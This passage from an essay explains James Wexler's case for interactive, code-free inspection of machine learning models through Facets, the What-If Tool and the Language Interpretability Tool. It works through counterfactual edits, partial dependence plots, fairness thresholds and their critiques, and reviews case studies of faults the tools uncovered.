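# James Wexler's case for visual, interactive inspection of machine learning models

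## What Wexler argues and where he argues it

James Wexler is a software engineer. With colleagues in Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), he built three open-source tools for examining machine learning systems: Facets (2017), the What-If Tool (2018) and the Language Interpretability Tool (2020). A machine learning model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input into a prediction. Wexler argues in blog posts, papers and tutorials that people should be able to inspect a model through a visual interface, by sorting, filtering and editing what they see on screen, without having to write code.

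Wexler starts from the fact that a model can score well overall and still fail for some inputs or some people. For example, a bank might use a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. Each applicant's record is a data point, and the properties in it, such as age, income and occupation, are its features. A slice is a subset of the records defined by one or more features, such as women over 50. Suppose the bank tests the model on 1,000 past applicants, 50 of them women over 50, and the model is right about 930 of the other 950 but only 25 of the 50. Its accuracy is 95.5% overall but only 50% for women over 50. The bank can't learn this from the overall score. Someone has to think of that slice, pull out its records and count the errors again, which usually means writing a small program.

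### From the data to the detective

Wexler's case for inspection starts with the training data, before there is a model to test. In *Facets*, which announced a pair of visualizations for such data, Wexler (2017) argued that debugging the data is as important as debugging the model. A dataset may contain hundreds of millions of data points with hundreds or thousands of features each, too much for anyone to understand by reading it. When an ordinary program gives a wrong result, an engineer checks the code. A model's behaviour also depends on the examples it learns from, so a mislabelled category or a column of missing values can spoil it even when the code is correct. In one census dataset that Wexler shows, a stray full stop in the test labels makes the evaluation wrong.

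Others in the group held the same view. A week earlier, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017), in *PAIR*, launched the initiative by remarking that machine learning engineers have a stronger need than other programmers to debug data as well as code. In a later talk, Viegas and Wattenberg (2021), in *Data visualization and designing AI*, advised engineers to "debug your data first, not your program", because they found that engineers' instinct was to start with the program. Wexler asks only for equal attention to data and code. His claim is safer, since one of the first failures he later reported from the What-If Tool was a bug in code.

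The next step concerns the trained model. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler (2018) wrote that good practitioners "act as detectives". They ask how changing a data point would affect the prediction, whether the model performs differently for various groups, including historically marginalized people, and how diverse the test data are. To answer such questions, they often write one-off code for a single model. Wexler argues that this is inefficient and makes it hard for people who do not program to help shape and improve models. His remedy is an interface that lets people investigate these questions with a mouse.

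In its strongest form, the argument is that making a model easier to question changes which questions get asked and who can ask them. An engineer who needs an afternoon of programming to answer each question will ask the ones whose answers she already half suspects. If she needs only a click, she can also follow idle curiosity, which is the most likely way to find a failure that nobody suspected. A loan officer who has never programmed may know that self-employed applicants report their income oddly, and with a visual interface she could check what the model does with them.

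An interface can have one of these two benefits without the other. It might help experts find bugs but be useless to everyone else, or be easy for non-experts to use but reveal nothing important. Wexler's wording on the second benefit has softened. The title of the 2018 post described probing as "code-free", the abstract of the 2019 paper on the same tool used the phrase "minimal coding", and according to the 2020 announcement of the Language Interpretability Tool, users needed to write a little Python.

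### Five user needs

Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) turned the argument into design requirements in *The What-If Tool*. They identified five "user needs" through usability studies of early versions of the tool. The studies began with people at Google who were already building models.

1. Test multiple hypotheses with minimal code. Users should be able to try an idea, see the result and try another, all in a graphical interface. Earlier research on how practitioners work with machine learning had also recommended tools for an iterative, exploratory process.
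2. Use visualizations as the medium for understanding. People explain a model's behaviour at the level of a single data point, of a feature or of a subgroup. Previous attempts to draw such explanations often became too complex to read, or relied on simple data. The authors therefore wanted several complementary views, so that users could check in one what they believed they had seen in another.
3. Test hypotheticals without access to the model's inner workings. A user may want to know how a higher age would affect the score, or what would have to change for a different outcome. Inputs and outputs are enough to answer either question, whatever kind of model produced them.
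4. Explore how the model performs where features intersect. The reason here is that averages hide things. Wexler and colleagues cite Buolamwini and Gebru's study of commercial image classifiers, in which three products did worst on darker-skinned women. They add that a model can be highly accurate on a subgroup while its rates of false positives and false negatives are wildly different. Since there are many ways to define a subgroup, the interface has to leave the choice of slice open.
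5. Evaluate potential improvements, for more than one model. Developers find it hard to track what happens when they move a classification threshold, the score above which a model's output counts as a "yes". Thresholds that give every group the same share of favourable predictions may still put subgroups with lower true positive rates at a disadvantage. Developers want to try such changes, and to compare an old version with a new one, before they retrain anything.

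The fourth need applies to the bank's failure with women over 50. The fifth applies to someone who owns a model and can change it, and a reporter investigating the bank could not change the bank's model. Wexler and colleagues first hoped to serve data journalists, activists and civil society groups. After trying the tool with a variety of users, they settled on people with some machine learning experience, because using it requires a trained model and a dataset.

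### Outside the model and inside it

The third need requires the What-If Tool to use black-box inspection, which means studying a model only through its inputs and outputs. Much research had instead tried to display the inner workings of neural networks. Wexler and colleagues give mostly practical reasons for their choice. Analysts cannot always access a model's internals, and displaying them requires code written for that particular model, which participants in the usability studies tended not to want. Very complex models may also have internals that no one can meaningfully interpret. Black-box inspection works on almost any model, so an analyst can ask the same question about a neural network and a simple linear classifier and compare the answers.

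This trade-off works well for a table of loan records, where every feature means something to a person. It works less well for photographs, because brightening a single pixel reveals little. Users of the What-If Tool can swap one image for another, but they can't chart how the prediction varies with an image feature.

Wexler had already worked on a method that starts from this difficulty. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), on which he is the fifth of seven authors, treats a network's internal state as "an aid, not an obstacle". Its method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), measures how much a concept people understand, such as stripes, matters to a prediction such as "zebra".

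An analyst first collects pictures that show the concept, and a second set of random pictures. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at some layer $l$, that is, the list of numbers $f_l(x)$ that the layer computes for a picture $x$. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the striped pictures from those of the random ones. The direction at right angles to the dividing boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector $v_C^l$. What remains is to find out how the network's score for class $k$, here "zebra", would change if the activations of a picture moved slightly in that direction:

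$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

The function $h_{l,k}$ computes the zebra score from the activations at layer $l$, so a positive $S$ means that a little more stripe raises the score. The final TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of all pictures labelled "zebra". Even a meaningless set of pictures will yield some vector. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

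On two widely used image networks, TCAV confirmed some expected associations, such as the importance of red for fire engines. It also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although the networks had not been trained to predict gender. For a stricter test, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions printed on them, some of them wrong, then measured accuracy on pictures without captions to see whether each network had relied on the image or the text. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test.

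Wexler and his co-authors gave the same problem to 50 online workers, who saw saliency maps, pictures that mark the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive. The workers picked the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This is a problem for the view that people should understand models by looking at them. It does not refute Wexler's case, because the workers saw fixed images and could not edit an input to test a hunch, but it does show that a user's feeling of having understood a display is weak evidence that they have.

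TCAV and the What-If Tool are meant for the same kind of user. Kim and colleagues wanted TCAV to require little or no machine learning expertise and to work without retraining the model. Unlike the What-If Tool, TCAV needs access to the model's activations and gradients, so an analyst cannot use it if she can get only the model's predictions. In 2019 Wexler and colleagues proposed combining the two approaches by letting the What-If Tool use a model's internals where they are available. Gradients could indicate which features most influence a prediction, and TCAV could help lay users understand a model's output.

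The Language Interpretability Tool carried out part of this plan for models that process text. Wexler and Tenney (2020) write in *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* that there is no "silver bullet" for analysis, and that practitioners have to combine many techniques, each of which often comes with its own software. The tool puts views that draw on the model's internals, such as maps of the words that count most towards a prediction, beside the What-If Tool's method of changing an input and running the model again. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, a paper to which Tenney and Wexler contributed equally, organize the tool around three questions: why the model made a prediction, when it performs poorly, and what happens under a controlled change in the input. Internals add most to answering the first question, and black-box inspection can deal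 with the other two.

### Limits, talks and later work

In the 2018 post, Wexler offered the tool's measurements as "a useful quantitative starting point" for assessing fairness, which he wrote takes "careful consideration of the overall context". He does not claim that an interface can settle whether a model is fair. The bank, for example, could aim to approve the same share of men and women or to be equally accurate about both, but these aims will usually conflict if the two groups repay at different rates. Software can find the thresholds that meet either aim, but choosing between them depends on how a refusal would affect the applicant and why the repayment rates differ, information that the loan records do not contain.

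Dataset size is another limit. In 2019 Wexler and colleagues wrote that the What-If Tool could handle about 100,000 rows of tabular data, or 2,000 small images, on an ordinary laptop. Wexler announced a tenfold increase in January 2021 in the tool's Google Group, *What if tool*. The hundreds of millions of data points he mentioned in the Facets post still far exceed that capacity. A user with a dataset of that size explores a sample, which may include too few members of a rare slice to show anything about it.

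He has also taught the method in person. At the 2020 ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (then FAT*, now FAccT), he and Andrew Zaldivar gave a hands-on tutorial on probing models for fairness, described in ACM FAccT's *Hands-on Tutorials*. They ran the What-If Tool inside a Python notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code, and paired it with SHAP, a program that helps explain how a model arrived at an individual prediction. At the NLP Summit, a conference on language processing, Wexler gave a talk with demonstrations, *The Language Interpretability Tool*. One question he offered there was whether a model behaves consistently when someone changes the verb tense of a text or the gender of a pronoun.

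Google Research's page about him, *James Wexler*, lists publications up to at least 2024, and the recent ones apply the same approach to large language models. He is a co-author of LLM Comparator, a visual tool for working out when and why one language model gives better answers than another. Another 2024 paper, on a tool called AutoHistograms, makes almost the same complaint as the 2018 post, that people who work with large collections of text often run a custom analysis for each one, which is cumbersome and difficult. This time a language model picks out the kinds of thing a collection mentions, such as the instruments in texts about music, and the user explores the resulting charts.

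## How counterfactuals, feature plots and slices probe a model

Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the What-If Tool on US census records, using two models that predict whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. One is a neural network with several layers, and the other is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Each model scores every person from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction of high income. They load the records of 500 people from the test data, and the tool draws each person as a dot, with the network's score on the horizontal axis and the linear classifier's on the vertical. Dots lie near the diagonal where the models agree, so the people worth a closer look are those far from it.

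### One person, two predictions

One of these people has capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares) of 3,411 dollars. The linear classifier predicts a high income for this person, while the network gives a score of 0.336 and predicts a low one. The authors change the capital gains to a hypothetical 20,000 dollars, leave the rest of the record alone and run the models again. The network's score rises to 0.991, so both models now predict a high income. This is unsurprising, since people with large capital gains tend to be rich.

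The authors then look up the nearest counterfactual, which is the most similar person, out of the 500, whom the network classifies as a high earner. This person is slightly younger, works longer hours and has capital gains of 0. The lack of gains is odd if higher gains raise the score, though the longer hours may explain it. Because the two people differ in three features, a side-by-side comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

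A partial dependence plot can. The tool takes one feature of one person, replaces its value with a series of others, runs the model each time and plots the scores. If $f$ is the model, $v$ the value under trial and $x_{-j}$ the rest of the person's record, the plot shows

$$g(v) = f(v, x_{-j})$$

There is also a global version, which makes the same replacement for all $n$ people in the loaded data and averages the scores:

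$$\bar{g}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, x_{-j}^{(i)})$$

The linear classifier's score only rises as capital gains rise, while the network's score first falls and then climbs. The global plot in Google PAIR's *Visualize Partial Dependence Plots*, a guide to the tool, shows the fall running from 0 to about 3,000 dollars. The person with 3,411 dollars is therefore near the bottom of the dip, and the score rises if their capital gains move towards either 20,000 or 0.

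The distribution of capital gains may explain the dip. About 90% of the people have capital gains of exactly 0, and the rest have values of up to 100,000. Google PAIR hypothesize that the network treats 0 as no information and a small amount above 0 as a sign of low income. A linear classifier can't make this distinction, because its single weight for capital gains can push the score in only one direction. Whether the dip is a fault depends on how the model is used. For example, a lender would find it hard to justify refusing someone because she had made a small profit on shares.

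An analyst could easily miss the dip. By default, the tool tries ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. If the lowest is 0 and the highest is 100,000, the values are about 11,000 apart and none falls inside the dip, so she has to narrow the range by hand to see it.

A changed prediction does not always mean much. In Google PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, a 42-year-old has a score of 0.472, and raising the age to 48 brings it to 0.510. This changes the prediction, but many other small edits would probably have done the same for someone so close to the threshold, so the size of the change in score is more informative than the new label.

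### What counts as nearest

To find a nearest counterfactual, the tool needs a measure of how different two people are. Wexler and colleagues chose a simple rule that requires no input from the user. For people $a$ and $b$, the distance on feature $j$ is

$$d_j(a,b) = \begin{cases} |a_j - b_j| / \sigma_j & \text{if the feature is numeric} \\ 0 & \text{if it is categorical and } a_j = b_j \\ \sum_v p_{j,v}^2 & \text{if it is categorical and } a_j \neq b_j \end{cases}$$

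Here $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the feature across the dataset, and $p_{j,v}$ is the share of people who have the value $v$. The sum of squares is the probability that two people drawn at random have the same value. Among the 500 people there are 339 men and 161 women, so a mismatch in sex costs

$$\left(\frac{339}{500}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{161}{500}\right)^2 \approx 0.46 + 0.10 = 0.56$$

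which is as much as a difference in age of 0.56 standard deviations. The tool then combines the distances for all features, either by adding them up (the L1 norm) or by taking the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm).

Under this rule, some differences add little to the distance between two people. If a dataset had ten equally common occupations, a mismatch in occupation would add only 0.1. If 90% of the people came from one country, a mismatch in country would add at least 0.81. The tool would therefore be much more likely to match someone with a person in another occupation than with a person from another country, even if occupation predicted income far better. In both the census example in Wexler's 2018 post and Google PAIR's walkthrough, the nearest counterfactual differs from the selected person in occupation and slightly in age. Because the rule makes such pairs more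 likely, they are weak evidence that either model gives occupation much weight.

The choice of norm also affects which candidate is nearest. Suppose one candidate differs from the selected person by 1.0 on a single feature, and another by 0.5 on each of three features. Under L1 the distances are 1.0 and 1.5, so the first candidate is nearer. Under L2 they are 1.0 and about 0.87, so the second is nearer. The authors made L1 the default because they considered it more intuitive for non-experts, and added L2 because early users asked for it. Google PAIR's *Find a Counterfactual* explains that people who run the tool in a notebook can supply their own distance measure. A model that predicts a number has no label to flip, so the tool looks for the most similar data point whose prediction differs by more than a set amount, by default one standard deviation of the predictions.

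*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a more common method, in which an algorithm searches for the smallest change to the person's own record that would produce a different output. It might find, for example, that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 5,000 dollars more. The What-If Tool searches only the loaded data, so it always returns an actual record rather than an impossible combination of features. In a small dataset, though, even the nearest record may differ from the person's in many ways.

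### Slices, errors and thresholds

Edits and plots show how a prediction responds to a change, while slices show how often the model is right, and for whom. The analyst specifies which feature holds the true answer, then slices the data by one feature or by the intersection of two, such as sex and race. For each slice, the tool shows a confusion matrix, a table that counts correct and incorrect predictions separately for "yes" and "no". A false positive is a wrong "yes", and a false negative is a wrong "no".

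Google PAIR probe a linear classifier this way, using data on 5,000 people from the 1994 census. At a threshold of 0.5, the model is wrong about 18% of them, with 10% false positives and 8% false negatives. It predicts a high income for 28% of the men and 10% of the women, but it is more accurate for women. Accuracy is a poor guide here because far fewer women in the data have high incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for every woman would be right about most of them while missing every one with a high income.

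The two types of error are seldom equally bad. As Google PAIR's *Relationship Between Cost Ratio and Thresholds* points out, wrongly keeping a patient out of intensive care may endanger her life, while wrongly admitting her wastes money. The user sets a cost ratio $r$, the cost of a false positive divided by that of a false negative, and the tool finds the threshold that minimizes

$$r \times \text{false positives} + \text{false negatives}$$

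on the loaded data. If each score were the exact probability of a high income, the best threshold would be $r/(1+r)$, or 0.5 for a ratio of 1 and 0.67 for a ratio of 2. In the walkthrough the tool arrives at 0.4 and 0.77. The model's scores are evidently not exact probabilities, though the first gap makes little difference: accuracy is about 82% at both 0.4 and 0.5.

The tool has five strategies for setting thresholds across slices.

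| Strategy | Thresholds | What the strategy aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | One for everyone | The lowest total cost of errors |
| Group thresholds | One per slice | The lowest cost of errors within each slice |
| Demographic parity | One per slice | The same share of "yes" predictions in each slice |
| Equal opportunity | One per slice | The same share of "yes" predictions among people whose true answer is "yes" |
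| Equal accuracy | One per slice | The same share of correct predictions in each slice |

In *Playing with AI Fairness*, an essay he wrote as PAIR's writer in residence, Weinberger gives each strategy an imaginary advocate on a lender's ethics panel. The advocate of a single threshold would accept a pool of borrowers with no women, as long as the lender judged everyone on merit. The advocate of group thresholds replies that past bias can make women look like worse risks than they are, for example because they have gaps in employment from maternity leave.

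Two of the strategies, equal opportunity and demographic parity, can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women would repay. A perfect model approves only those who would repay. It satisfies equal opportunity, since everyone who would repay gets a loan, but violates demographic parity, since it approves 60% of the men and 30% of the women. To achieve demographic parity by approving 45 of each, the lender must refuse 15 men who would repay and lend to 15 women who would not. Equal opportunity then fails, because only 75% of the creditworthy men get loans, compared with 100% of the creditworthy women. Equal accuracy still holds, because the lender is right about 85% of each group.

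Hardt, Price and Srebro object to demographic parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because it rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups differ in their true outcomes. Google's machine learning lesson *Fairness* points out that a model can sometimes satisfy both demographic parity and equality of opportunity. In the example above, a lender could approve 30 men who would repay, and 30 women of whom only 15 would. Half of the creditworthy people and 30% of all applicants in each group would then get loans, but the lender would have turned away 45 creditworthy applicants.

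In the census walkthrough, demographic parity requires a threshold of 0.78 for men and 0.12 for women, which gives both groups 16% "yes" predictions. To find this pair, the tool tries thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 for one group, matches each with the threshold that gives the other group the closest share of "yes" predictions, and keeps the pair with the lowest cost of errors. Since slightly over 3,300 of the 5,000 people are men, about 400 men lose a favourable prediction and only about 100 women gain one, which might surprise someone who chose demographic parity to help women.

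The definition of equal opportunity needs care. Hardt and colleagues define it as equal true positive rates. With $A$ for the group, $Y$ for the true answer and $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, this means

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

Wexler and colleagues cite their paper, but the definition they print requires similar percentages of correct predictions among the people whom the model predicts as positive. That is equal precision:

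$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid A=0, \hat{Y}=1) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid A=1, \hat{Y}=1)$$

Equal precision and equal true positive rates are different conditions. Suppose 60 men and 30 women would repay a loan, and the lender approves 50 men, of whom 45 repay, and 20 women, of whom 18 repay. Precision is 90% for both groups, but 75% of the creditworthy men get loans and only 60% of the creditworthy women do. Weinberger first explains equal opportunity as Hardt and colleagues do, but a few lines later describes it as being wrong equally often about the people the lender approves, which is again equal precision. Wexler and colleagues discuss true positive rates elsewhere in the paper, so their wording is most likely a slip. A user can check the result by calculating the true positive rates from the confusion matrices.

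### What changing one field can prove

A confusion matrix shows how often a model is wrong about a group, but not why. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations can produce identical statistics of this kind even if they have different causal structures and people might judge them differently. Hypothetical edits seem to avoid this problem. Wexler and colleagues suggest asking, for example, whether a woman would have got a loan if she were male, and an analyst can test this by changing only the gender in her record.

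Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that this answers the question. They imagine Nora, a Latina applicant whom a lender refuses. Asking whether she would have got the loan if she had not been Latina requires imagining a Nora who differs only in race. They argue that this makes sense only if race is a physical attribute that could be changed without changing the rest of the person, a view they consider scientifically outdated. If race is instead a position in society, bound up with ancestry, appearance and power, then Nora could not differ only in race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue similarly that social relations and meanings are part of what sex is, so an analyst can't treat sex as a separate cause while holding those relations and meanings fixed.

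Census records illustrate this objection. Occupation, working hours and marital status all vary with sex, but changing "male" to "female" in a record doesn't change them. If another field lists the person as a husband, the edited record matches no one in the 1994 census.

The objection to nearest counterfactuals concerns similarity. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker hold that "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true if Y happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which X does. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that similarity is vague, and that different rankings of the worlds can give contradictory answers. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust, yet a world after a nuclear war is very different from ours. The What-If Tool avoids this vagueness by using a fixed formula for distance, but the formula is a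 convention, and switching from L1 to L2 can change which counterfactual is nearest. The nearest counterfactual is also a different person, so her high score does not show what would have raised the first person's score, which is why the census example needed the plot.

Partial dependence plots have a related weakness. They treat the feature on the axis as independent of all the others, and *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a page in the documentation of the widely used software library scikit-learn, warns that this creates "absurd data points" when features are correlated. A global plot for education, for example, includes predictions for every 17-year-old in the data as if they had a doctorate. Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, explain that the plot then depends on the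 model's output in regions where it had little or no training data and its output is very uncertain. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) covers attacks that make such plots deliberately deceptive. A dishonest owner could alter the model's output only for impossible records, which would change the plot without affecting any real applicant. One alternative is to plot the average prediction for people who actually have each value, but then a feature that the model ignores can appear to matter because it is correlated with one that the model uses.

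The best reply is that these probes describe the model, not the world. A model is a function, so what it returns when one input changes can be computed exactly, whatever race or sex may be. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend this distinction for Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the features. One version breaks the correlations between features, as a hypothetical edit does, and the other preserves them. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each version, and set the top features to their average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the ranking from the version that breaks correlations. The version that preserves correlations did better at finding which of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug.

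The loan result supports the reply only as a claim about the model, because the test changed one feature at a time and held the others fixed. Real applicants can't do that. Huang and Grote note that income affects savings, so advice that treats the two as independent may be impossible to follow. Editing an applicant's record shows what the bank's model would have done with different values, but it is a poor guide to what she should do next.

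Huang and Grote think, however, that the narrow answer can be enough to challenge a past decision. If the model would have approved the same application had it listed a different race, the applicant has grounds to demand a review. They also think she need not rely on the nearest counterfactual. In their example, the smallest change that would have got a man called Kenji hired is one more year of experience, but he would also have been hired if he were white. An employer who reported only the smallest change would hide that race made a difference. They therefore propose letting people run several queries of their own on a model, which supports the What-If Tool's editor more than its counterfactual button.

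Changing several features one at a time may still miss the effect of changing them together. Huang and Grote describe a possible model that rejects an applicant and would still reject her if only her race were changed to white or only her sex to male, but would accept her if both were changed. With $k$ such features, there are $2^k - 1$ combinations of changes to test, even if each feature has only one alternative value.

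Counterfactual edits help least when the model never receives the sensitive feature. If a bank removes sex from its data, editing sex can't change any score, yet occupation and working hours may still act as proxies for it. Chen and colleagues accept that a method which looks only at the features a model uses will miss this. So although an edit that changes the score proves that the model uses the field, an unchanged score doesn't show that the model is fair. Slices can still reveal a difference in treatment if someone has recorded each applicant's sex. The What-If Tool lets an analyst add a feature to the data for display only, so she can compare the bank's errors for men and women without giving the model their sex.

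## Does interactive exploration find real failures?

Wexler and his colleagues support the claim mostly with cases in which somebody opened a model or dataset in one of the tools, noticed something odd and looked for the cause.

### Faults that somebody confirmed

The smallest case comes from the Facets announcement. Wexler and his colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories, and arranged the pictures in a grid, with a row for each label in the dataset and a column for each label a model had predicted. The model had predicted "frog" for a small percentage of the pictures labeled "cat", and one of those pictures did show a frog. One bad label hardly matters among so many, but an accuracy score could not have revealed it, because accuracy is measured against the labels, so the frog counts as the model's mistake.

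Wexler and colleagues describe a more serious fault in their 2019 paper. A researcher at a large technology company was studying a regression model (one that predicts a number) that the company already used in production. The researcher loaded 2,000 randomly chosen data points, edited some values by hand and then checked the partial dependence plots. For one feature, the plot was completely flat for every data point the researcher looked at, although it should have had a large effect. A flat plot doesn't always indicate a fault, since a model may have learned that a feature adds nothing. The researcher therefore checked the code and found that, although the model had learned to use the feature, a bug stopped the feature from reaching it when it made live predictions.

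The bug had gone unnoticed for some time. An accuracy test on the training side would not have caught it, because the feature was present there. Wexler's 2018 post mentions a Google team that found an ignored feature and fixed a bug, which is probably the same incident. Neither account gives a figure for how much the bug reduced accuracy.

The best example supporting Wexler's argument is a model that predicted a patient's next health reading from an earlier reading, the time since then and a few other features. A software engineer compared two versions of the model, trained on different datasets, and saw that the older version almost always predicted higher values. The engineer then plotted the earlier reading against the later one in each training set. In the older version's set, the later reading was almost always higher, which made no sense to the engineer. The code that prepared the data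 had swapped the two readings.

The error scores had looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the test data. Suppose a patient's reading falls from 140 to 130. After the swap, the record shows a rise from 130 to 140, so the model learns to add about ten, and this counts as correct on a test set with the same swap. Given a real patient at 140, the model would predict 150 when the likely answer is 130. The engineer said it "was just solving a different problem". No score computed on that test set could have exposed the fault. Having a second model helped the engineer, because predictions that are too high are hard to recognize without something to compare them with. LLM Comparator, a later tool that Wexler worked on, applies the same side-by-side method to the answers of language models.

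In all three cases the display only raised a suspicion, and looking at the picture or the code settled whether it was right. The smile detector in Wexler's 2018 post is not comparable evidence, because Wexler and his colleagues already knew what was missing from its training data. They deliberately trained it on photographs of celebrities without any examples from one group of people, to show how the What-If Tool can help uncover such a gap. A real test would give the model to people who did not know about the gap and count how many of them found it, and Wexler reports no such test.

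### The model of Boston police stops

A group of MIT students used the What-If Tool to study whether the Boston police were fair in deciding whom to frisk. They took a public dataset of more than 150,000 police encounters from 2011 to 2015 and trained a linear classifier to predict whether the officer had searched or frisked the person. Its inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the date, time and location, and the officer's name.

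The students had not planned to look closely at the officers. But when they looked up nearest counterfactuals, many differed from the original record only in the officer, date and time. They concluded that age, gender and race mattered, as they had expected, but that the officer mattered most. Wexler hopes a quick interface will produce unplanned findings like this one.

Wexler and colleagues present the case as a success and do not discuss its limits. The tool's distance rule favours matches that differ in a feature with many values, as it did with occupation in the census data. If 500 officers appeared equally often, a different officer would add only 0.002 to the distance between two records, so the tool would pick such matches even if race or sex affected the score more. The students also concentrated on records with scores close to 0.5, whose predictions flip easily. And because they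 ignored differences in date and time, which the model also used, some of the flips may not be due to the officer. Changing only the officer's name in a record would show whether the officer was enough to flip the model's prediction.

It would not settle the question for the police. The model predicts recorded decisions, and Wexler and colleagues do not report how accurately. An officer with only three recorded stops, all ending in a frisk, could get a large weight by chance. Even a reliable weight might not reflect the officer's own judgement. An officer in a unit that looks for guns will frisk more people than one on traffic duty. The listed inputs include location but not assignment, so the model could use the officer's name as a stand-in for assignment. To separate judgement from assignment, the students would have had to compare officers who did the same work in the same places.

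The data also cover only people the police had already stopped. Suppose the police stop 200 of 1,000 Black residents and frisk 40 of them, and stop 50 of 1,000 white residents and frisk 15. They have frisked 4% of the Black residents and 1.5% of the white ones. Among those stopped, however, the frisk rate is 20% for Black people and 30% for white people, which seems to favour Black people.

The students' analysis of equal opportunity also can't show whether any frisk was justified. They concluded that white people had the most advantage and Hispanic people a slight one, while Asian people had a significant disadvantage and Black people a slight one. But the "true answer" in this model is whether the officer frisked the person, whereas in a loan model it is whether the person repaid. The comparison therefore measures how faithfully the model reproduces the frisks in each group. The finding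 about officers is still a good reason to ask the department how its officers differ, but it needs to be confirmed.

### Pronouns and occupations

The main bias test in the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) paper concerns coreference, or working out which person a pronoun refers to. It uses Winogender, a dataset that Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues built for this purpose in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). In one of their sentences, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late". The pronoun refers to the paramedic, and still should if "she" becomes "he".

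Tenney and colleagues loaded a coreference model and selected the occupations in which fewer than 25% of US workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the person in that occupation, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns only 37.5% of the time.

They do not say how many sentences these figures are based on, but the dataset's design limits the number. Rudinger and colleagues wrote two sentence templates for each of 60 occupations, and the pronoun refers to the person in that occupation in only one of the two. Each template has two versions, one with a specific second person ("the passenger") and one with "someone". That makes at most 120 relevant sentences per pronoun, and far fewer for male-dominated occupations alone. If both figures come from the same number of sentences, as the balanced design implies, the smallest number that fits the percentages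 is 24, with 20 correct for male pronouns and 9 for female ones. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but with 24 sentences each percentage is uncertain by roughly 15 to 20 points either way.

The tutorial *Gender Bias in Coreference*, on the Learning Interpretability Tool's website, describes the same test but gives 91% for male pronouns and 37% for female ones. It doesn't explain why these figures differ from the paper's. With 24 sentences, two more correct answers would account for the difference, so the direction of the bias is much better established than its size.

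The test also confirmed a failure that researchers already knew about. In 2018, Rudinger and colleagues found that three coreference systems matched male pronouns to the occupation more often than female ones. The rates ranged from 72% against 29% in a rule-based system to 87% against 80% in a neural one. LIT made it easy to repeat the check on a new model, which is useful, but its users knew what to look for. Rudinger and colleagues warn that their sentences can show that a system is biased but cannot prove that it is free of bias. *WinoPron* (2024), which revises the dataset, reports flaws in the original that make it less reliable for evaluation.

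The paper's other two examples are weaker evidence that interactive exploration finds real failures. In one, Tenney and colleagues searched a set of film reviews for the word "not" and found that a model had correctly classified all 56 reviews containing it as positive or negative. This is reassuring, but a model that misclassified 5% of such reviews would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of getting all 56 right. In the other, a model that summarizes news articles had written that a cricketer "was replaces as captain by former captain". Tenney and colleagues retrieved the 25 most similar training examples and found the word "captain" 34 times and "former" 16 times, which they took as a sign that the training data had made the model more likely to produce the phrase. But a search for similar examples will tend to return similar words whatever caused the error. A stronger test would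 be to remove those examples, retrain the model and see whether the error disappeared.

### Patterns that are not there

These are successes that the tools' developers chose to publish. Wexler and colleagues tried early versions of the What-If Tool with four teams and eight individuals at Google, but they do not report how many found a fault or how many spent time on a pattern that turned out not to be one. They also had no comparison group. The researcher with the flat plot might have found the bug as quickly with a short script that shuffled each feature in turn and checked whether the predictions changed.

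False leads are a known risk of exploring data by eye. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) gave people an interactive tool and synthetic data, so the researchers knew which patterns were real. Over 60% of the insights participants reported were false. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) describes the participants as 28 moderately experienced analysts.

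The statistical reason is simple. If an analyst runs $m$ independent tests where there is nothing to find, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^m$$

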